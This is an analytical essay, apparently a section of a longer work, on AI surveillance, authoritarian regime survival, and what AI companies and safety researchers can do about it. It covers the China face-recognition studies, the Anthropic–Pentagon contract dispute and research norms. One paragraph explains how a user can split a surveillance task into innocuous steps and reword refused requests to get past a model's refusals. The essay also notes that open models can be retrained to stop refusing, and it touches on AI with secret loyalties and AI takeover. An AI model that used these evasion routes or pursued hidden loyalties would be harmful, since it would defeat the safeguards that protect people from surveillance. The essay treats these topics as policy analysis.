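80,000 Hours said in the EA Forum version of *Stable totalitarianism* that it had updated the article after feedback, but it did not specify which parts. The estimate is now 1 in 330, about a hundred times higher than the 1 in 30,000 that Althaus criticized. Both figures are below 1 percent, but if the stakes are the same, the higher one would justify giving the problem much more attention. An estimate that can change this much is weak support for any precise ranking of the problem.

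### Face recognition and unrest in China

One part of the path can be measured. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps Chinese officials suppress unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with face recognition companies.

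When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter, so the agencies evidently expected the technology to help control unrest.

It was harder to test whether it did. Police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might wrongly suggest that face recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which officials can't control. They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and also considered whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. From these they predicted how much unrest the weather would produce in each prefecture. They then checked whether the same weather had less effect where the police already had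 more AI. Leaving out the adjustments, their model is

unrest = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃(*A* × *W*)

Here *A* is the amount of face recognition AI that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* measures how favorable the weather is to unrest. All three quantities are in standard deviations. The estimate for *b*₂ is 0.92, so favorable weather goes with much more unrest. The estimate for *b*₃ is −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cuts the effect of the weather by about a quarter, to 0.69. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. The cameras alone made no clear difference.

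AI bought by public bodies outside the security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments. But the evidence is not very strong, because the estimate for *b*₃ is only about twice its standard error and the gap between the results for police AI and other AI could be due to chance.

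Two other findings bear on how long a regime might last. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Police in Xinjiang had depended on a large, tired workforce, and the change in hiring suggests that AI can reduce that dependence. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in China may therefore improve the tools available to other governments.

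None of this shows that AI keeps the Chinese government in power. Beraja and colleagues wrote that they did not take their findings to show that China's stability comes primarily from AI "(yet)." Their data cover local unrest, including demands for material aid and threats of boycotts, and exclude the few national events. A government could face fewer local protests and still be just as likely to fall in a national crisis.

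Comparisons between countries have a similar limit. In work quoted by Democracy Digest, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protest. But digital repression covers more than AI surveillance, and a lower risk of protest does not necessarily mean that a regime will last longer.

### Why AI may let dictators down

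In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can help autocrats in the short run but doubt that it can deliver reliable, preemptive control. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, as face recognition does. Lowering it catches more opponents but also leads the police to detain more harmless people, which may provoke a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that more data and better engineering cannot remove it.

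In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 1,000 are planning an uprising. With a strict threshold, the software flags half of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else, so the police receive the names of 500 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. With a loose threshold, it flags 90 percent of the plotters and 2 percent of everyone else, so the police receive the names of 900 plotters and about 200,000 innocent people. Flagging 400 more plotters puts another 190,000 innocent people at risk, which may turn some of them into opponents.

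Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to switch between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it. They call this "threshold whiplash." Their example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. In November 2022, after almost three years of strict controls, protests broke out across the country, with people holding up blank sheets of paper. The government announced a sweeping relaxation on December 7.

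The example shows that heavy surveillance did not prevent nationwide protests. It is weaker evidence that surveillance can't help a regime last, because the Communist Party stayed in power after giving up the policy. The strict lockdowns also resulted more from officials' decisions than from badly calibrated software.

The backlash also depends on whom the police wrongly detain. In Xinjiang, most of the people the police confined belonged to minorities with little power over the government. A regime can tolerate many false alarms if they fall on people whose anger doesn't threaten it. Better software could also reduce both false alarms and missed threats without eliminating either, and a dictator only needs predictions accurate enough to stop opponents from organizing.

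But repression may make those predictions worse. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma," in which frightened people hide their opinions, so their data are less useful for training AI. Using data on censorship in China, the researcher found that censorship AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in crises, when people reveal what they really think and a regime most needs the system to work. This problem applies to software that judges opinions, but not to facial recognition, which doesn't depend on people revealing what they think.

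Rulers also need people to act on what the software finds. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian argues that "seeing is not enforcing," because a regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey. Feldstein took the opposite view in an earlier article, summarized by The Living Library, listing help with disloyal agents among AI's advantages for autocrats.

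Both can be right about different parts of the job. Software can replace an officer who watches screens, and it can monitor the remaining officers, as the police app in Xinjiang did. But that app did not stop worn-out officials from coaching villagers through their interviews. Until machines can also make the arrests, a regime will need many people to obey it, and present surveillance alone will not make its rule permanent.

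### Surveillance as a risk factor

Present AI could still make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, uses Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not be an existential risk itself but raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity's prospects but could push countries to develop or use weapons that would.

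Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance makes a lasting, global, repressive autocracy more likely because governments are adopting it faster than they are creating laws to restrain it. They cite Feldstein's observation that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programs, and ask how such governments will cope with more powerful systems. They don't estimate how much surveillance increases the risk.

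The size of the effect matters because almost anything could be a risk factor. Surveillance would be one even if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny only from 0.30 percent to 0.31 percent, and so might a bad harvest that brought a dictator to power.

Surveillance could most plausibly raise this risk by keeping a regime in power until much more capable AI arrives. A government that survives until then could use the new systems against all three forces that ended earlier regimes. It could buy, copy or steal those systems rather than invent them.

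The regime that faces a 1 percent yearly danger from each force has about a 74 percent chance of surviving ten years. If AI reduced the danger from internal resistance by a quarter, the same proportion by which police AI weakened the effect of the weather in China, that chance would rise to about 76 percent. If the 2.5 percent estimate for holding one great power rose in proportion, it would reach about 2.57 percent, an added probability of roughly 1 in 1,500.

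That is a small increase, and the yearly risks are invented. Applying the Chinese result to the survival of a whole government is also speculative. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that existential-risk researchers don't require a high probability to consider a danger worth reducing. By that standard, an effect of this size would justify having some people study present surveillance, but not moving most alignment researchers to the subject.

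If advanced AI were three years away, the same reduction would add less than one percentage point to the regime's chance of surviving until it arrived, compared with about three points if it were thirty years away. This gives some support to Dafoe's remark that domestic politics matters less on short timelines.

In some accounts, gradual harm leads to a different outcome. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that governments are building AI into their basic functions, including surveillance, in ways that make it increasingly hard to remove. Veitch expects autonomous systems to move beyond legal and state control and cause large, irreversible harm, and considers authoritarian states as vulnerable as democracies.

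If Veitch is right, a dictator who relies on AI surveillance may lose power to the system instead of ruling forever. Today's surveillance technology would then contribute to the loss of control that alignment researchers feared. But the argument comes mainly from legal theory. A face-matching program cannot take over a police force, so the danger would have to come from much more autonomous systems.

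### What data would settle the question

The most direct test would compare how long autocracies survive with and without heavy AI surveillance. This would require records of how intensively each government uses the technology, which Feldstein's index does not provide. Even with those records, the test would be slow. Suppose that 45 autocracies use AI surveillance heavily and 45 do not, that 3 percent of the second group fall each year, and that heavy use cuts this rate by a quarter. After ten years, about 10 of the heavy users and 14 of the others would have fallen, assuming that a new autocracy replaced each one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A clear result would take around 80 years, which might be too late for it to be useful.

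Researchers could get earlier evidence by studying protests that were prevented. An economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) warned that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" as they get better at preventing unrest. A fall in protests and arrests could therefore mean that people are content or that they are afraid. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2022) try to measure prevention separately from violence against protesters. They use security alerts that warn of protests in advance, reasoning that protests become harder to predict when a government is preventing them.

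National crises would be more informative than ordinary years. If police in several countries bought similar systems at different times, researchers could compare how security forces behaved during coups, disputed successions and mass protests before and after the purchase. The most useful records would show whether officers obeyed. The Xinjiang leaks show how many people the software flagged and how many the police detained, but researchers studying regime survival would also need to know how many alerts officers ignored, and whether they ignored fewer as the software improved.

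## What safety researchers could do about surveillance, and why they began to

Even a small effect on the long-term risk could justify some work on surveillance if safety researchers had a way to reduce it. In 2016, few of them made anything police would buy. By 2026, some ran companies whose language models the US military used on its classified networks. This gave them influence over some kinds of surveillance, but almost none over the cameras in Xinjiang.

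### Where an engineer could intervene

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six government and police systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use. The systems are the IJOP; Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces; Flock Safety's license plate cameras in the United States; British police's face recognition vans; Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza; and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud.

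The researchers found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as police access to records that other agencies had collected, and safeguards that users could ignore. They had expected the features to differ. None of this required highly capable AI. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any planned protest.

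Rules for users did little to prevent abuse. Officers who search Flock's records have to enter a reason, but investigators found many entries too vague for a useful audit. Israel's military said analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law. Reporters found that the analysts spent 20 seconds on each one, to confirm that the target was male.

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally shut down. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens, and the city cited data showing that it performed worse than the existing method. Testing can therefore stop a harmful system, at least where the government is willing to act on the results. The police in Xinjiang would probably have kept using the IJOP even if a test had shown that it flagged more Uyghurs than Han Chinese.

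Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments will find new uses for their systems, and to build protections into the software instead of trusting users to follow rules. They also warn about features that encode ethnicity or religion. The advice works only if developers are willing to follow it, and Dahua, with its "Uyghur warnings," was not willing. The study also can't show which protections work best, because the researchers looked for features that enable repression and left features that limit it for later work.

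### Refusals, usage policies and bans

A company that sells access to a language model can limit what customers do with it. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and run a separate program, called a classifier, that checks requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. It can also publish a usage policy and close the accounts of customers who break it. Much of this work is close to alignment research, which weakens the claim that alignment researchers had no useful skills to offer.

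Refusals work best when the user is open about the purpose. A model may refuse to list dissidents for arrest, but a police officer can ask it to translate some posts, then extract the names, then match the names to addresses. Each request looks like ordinary office work. If the job takes ten steps and the model refuses each one 5 percent of the time, the officer will complete all ten without a refusal about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and can reword any request the model refuses. A classifier that checks the whole series has a better chance of detecting the purpose, but it could also flag legitimate researchers, many of whom translate posts and extract names.

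Some evidence suggests that refusals matter to governments. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the US Defense Department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, the department probably would not have asked for fewer refusals if it expected none. But it may have been thinking more of refusals involving weapons than surveillance.

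OpenAI has banned some users who were building surveillance tools. In February 2025 it reported closing accounts whose users were debugging code and writing sales pitches for software to monitor protests against China in Western countries. That October it reported banning an account, probably linked to a Chinese government body, whose user wanted help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. These cases show that some builders of such tools use American chatbots, but they don't show how many others OpenAI missed.

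They also show how little a ban can achieve. The protest-monitoring software itself seemed to run on a model from Meta that anyone could download. A company can't cut off customers who run a model on their own computers, and a skilled user can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also write limits into its contracts. The best-known attempt to restrict surveillance this way ended in court.

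In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its language model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language.

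Amodei refused on February 26. Ten years earlier he had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which left privacy and policy to others. Now he had a product that a government wanted to use, so he could set conditions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable for them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI, he wrote, can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life."

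Seemingly harmless data can identify someone. For example, in a city of a million people, location data might show an unnamed phone in a building with 200 residents at night and at a company with 500 employees during the day. If people chose their employers at random, there would be only about a one in ten chance that any of the owner's neighbors worked there too. The two places are therefore usually enough to identify the owner and link them to every clinic, church and meeting they have visited with the phone.

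Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)," DW reported. The Pentagon asked that AI be available for "all lawful purposes," according to Scientific American.

The two sides disagreed in practice because they meant different things by "mass surveillance." If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, a contract that allows only lawful uses already excludes it. But Lawfare pointed out that the term has no fixed meaning in American law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with images of known terrorists would be mass surveillance, and legal. Analyzing purchased location data might be legal too, so Parnell's assurance didn't necessarily cover the practice that worried Amodei. Anthropic's wording was also vague, and a court might have struggled to say what it prohibited.

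OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28. The original wording allowed use for all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed to stronger terms, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported before anyone had formally signed them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the new language, which bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

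The new terms address the purchased data that Amodei had written about, but they prohibit only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An agency that picked up many Americans' records while collecting data on foreigners could argue that it had complied. To enforce the terms, OpenAI planned to run the model on cloud servers, where it could use its own classifiers, and to involve staff with security clearances. Few people outside the company and the department will be able to check whether these measures work, because the networks are classified.

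On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Amodei had pointed out that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each.

On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

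A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. That concern applies more to a weapon or a battle plan than to a database of Americans' web browsing, but the designation covered all of the company's products.

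On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

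Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal did not leave the Pentagon without language models, because OpenAI signed within two days. But the publicity probably helped produce OpenAI's stronger terms, so Anthropic may have limited surveillance more through the public dispute than through its own contract.

### A line around Americans

Some critics outside the United States objected that Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. In the same statement, Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. OpenAI's terms likewise cover "U.S. persons and nationals." Neither company's limits would prevent the US government from using a language model to profile millions of people in Kenya or France.

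One defense of protecting citizens' privacy more than foreigners' is that governments have far more power over their own citizens, whom they can arrest, tax and prosecute. But the United States also uses force abroad, in wars and drone strikes, and the foreigners it watches can't vote against the officials responsible. Someone who regards privacy as a human right has no reason to care about it only for citizens.

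The line between domestic and foreign surveillance is easier to defend if the main concern is permanent tyranny. A government that wants to entrench itself has to control its own population first, and domestic surveillance helps it suppress internal resistance. Protecting only Americans still leaves a gap, because a government trying to dominate the world would also have to watch foreigners.

### What reaches Huawei and Hikvision

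None of these measures affects the face recognition software that Huawei and Hikvision sell. That software does not take requests that it could refuse, and the police can run it on their own equipment without an account at an American AI company. Most of the IJOP's known rules also do not require a language model.

Some measures affect Chinese companies directly. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but those firms lost access only to Claude, and China has its own language models. Amodei also supports export controls on advanced chips. These controls could slow work like that of Geedge Networks, whose researchers complained of a chip shortage in 2024. The controls would do less to stop face recognition, which needs far less computing power than a large language model.

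Computer-vision researchers are closer to the source of surveillance technology. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* summarizes a 2025 study in Nature in which Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. They found that most of the work focused on detecting humans. According to Nature Asia, in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Papers often called these people "objects," which obscured the connection to surveillance.

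Kalluri (2023), an earlier version of the study, looked at institutions whose papers had contributed to patents. At 74 percent of them, most of those papers had contributed to surveillance patents. In total, the researchers linked computer-vision papers to more than 11,000 such patents. According to 404 Media, they concluded that the field is "a foundational layer for a paradigm of surveillance."

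The study shows that surveillance companies draw heavily on open research, but not how much harm resulted. Many patents never become products. Data about people can also serve harmless purposes, such as helping a driverless car avoid pedestrians. The 90 percent figure comes from a sample of only 100 papers, so it has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but even 84 percent would be high.

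Researchers could agree not to publish work that mainly helps to identify people. Suppose 50 groups each have a 10 percent chance per year of publishing a better way to recognize faces in poor light. Someone will almost certainly publish it within a year. If 45 groups hold back, the chance falls to 41 percent, and the average wait rises from about one year to two and a half. Even very wide agreement therefore delays the method without preventing it. It would also not affect the methods that Hikvision already uses.

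Publicity has had more direct but limited effects, as IPVM's exposure of Huawei and Hikvision showed. Governments can go further by restricting what their police may buy and how long they may keep data. Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on data sharing between agencies, and performance standards that a system must meet before a trial begins. Such laws would cover Hikvision cameras as well as American chatbots, but only in countries that pass and enforce them.

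| Measure | Language models | Face recognition from Huawei or Hikvision |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse | Yes, unless users can retrain them | No |
| Usage policies and bans | Yes, if the company runs the model | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's contract terms | Yes, for their own models | No |
| Chip export controls | Partly | Very little |
| Norms for computer-vision research | Very little | Partly, for new methods |
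| Laws on police purchases and data | Yes, where governments enforce them | Yes, where governments enforce them |

The measures AI companies control mostly apply only to language models. An alignment researcher in 2019 was right to think that better training methods would not help people in Kashgar. It is harder to defend the broader claim that people worried about AI could do nothing, since they could have supported investigators or argued for laws on police purchases.

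### From totalitarianism to power concentration

Since then, existential-risk researchers have paid more attention to how people might use AI to take or keep power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* rates the risk of a small group using AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else as one of the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours had given stable totalitarianism a lower rating, "sometimes recommended". It knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time.

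The profile has little in common with Human Rights Watch's reports. It opens with present-day inequality, including the almost six billion people who live in countries without free and fair elections, then turns to what much more capable AI might do. In its main scenario, a fictional American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and gradually gains control of the government's decisions. The profile describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, none centered on today's police cameras and databases: seizing control of institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and distorting what the public knows.

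*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is also about future AI. It examines how a small group could seize power with AI systems that obey one leader, have secret loyalties, or give a few people abilities nobody else has. Such systems could end a ruler's dependence on people to enforce orders, which surveillance alone does not do. Existing surveillance plays at most a supporting role in the report.

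Sania and colleagues contrast their subject with risks that depend on the most advanced AI, citing *AI-Enabled Coups*. They want policymakers and developers to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current risk. Still, they thank Hadshar for feedback, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the Oxford program behind their study. By 2026, existential-risk funding supported research on the IJOP.

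### Why interest grew

One explanation is that AI became able to process everything a government collects. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, published by Transformer, Ball (2026) recalls that the NSA struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved. After spending billions of dollars, it could point to only one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. The agency had collected far more data than it could analyze, and language models remove much of that limit. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical."

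This explanation fits the view that the field chose its subjects deliberately. A researcher who had left surveillance to others because it used simple software would have reason to reconsider once it used the systems that alignment researchers study. Amodei similarly justifies his position by saying that AI's capabilities have grown faster than the law.

But the change was smaller than Bader's remark implies. Neither the IJOP nor the public monitoring system that Dafoe described in 2018 needed a language model. Language models made it much easier to analyze messages and other text, but their earlier absence doesn't explain why researchers had paid so little attention to phone records and checkpoints.

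AI surveillance also became a threat within the United States. Ball opens with an imagined crackdown in which federal agents use AI-run fake accounts to infiltrate protest groups in an American city, then use face recognition to identify the members. Sania and colleagues report that Flock has installed its cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that few US laws limit what the government can do with AI.

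If this is why interest grew, it supports the charge of blindness. The abuses in Xinjiang were far worse than anything in Ball's scenario, and they had actually happened. A field that reacted only when people like its own members were at risk would have been judging the danger by how close it was to them. Both companies' terms covered only Americans, which fits this explanation.

A more favorable reading is that a researcher could have known all about Xinjiang and still waited for a problem closer to home because they could affect it. American researchers have more influence over Congress and their own employers than over the police in Urumqi. Anyone worried that the first people to control very powerful AI might keep power forever also has good reason to watch the country where many of the leading AI companies are based.

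The argument for studying totalitarianism also changed. The older case depended on a regime lasting for thousands of years. In its newer profile, 80,000 Hours argues that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the people controlling AI do so. This made the subject an extension of the field's main concern and brought in technical work that alignment researchers already knew how to do, such as testing AI systems for hidden loyalties.

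A change of argument best fits the explanation that researchers chose deliberately, because it suggests that they compared the problems again and reached a different answer. But the new argument needed little new evidence. Karnofsky and Dafoe had both warned of such dangers by 2018, so researchers weighing these dangers carefully could have reached the same conclusion then.

Better language models, fears about American government and the new argument about misaligned AI all became prominent within a few years, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. What people wrote is more informative. The argument about misaligned AI explains the ranking of power concentration, which gives little attention to today's surveillance cameras. Amodei's refusal combined fears about government with the improvement in language models, because he was worried about what AI could now do with Americans'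 data.

Neither fits the study of the six systems as well. Sania and colleagues gave Xinjiang as much attention as the United States, and found that the harm did not depend on advanced AI. Much of their evidence on the IJOP came from investigations published between 2018 and 2021, so someone in the field could have written that part at least four years earlier.
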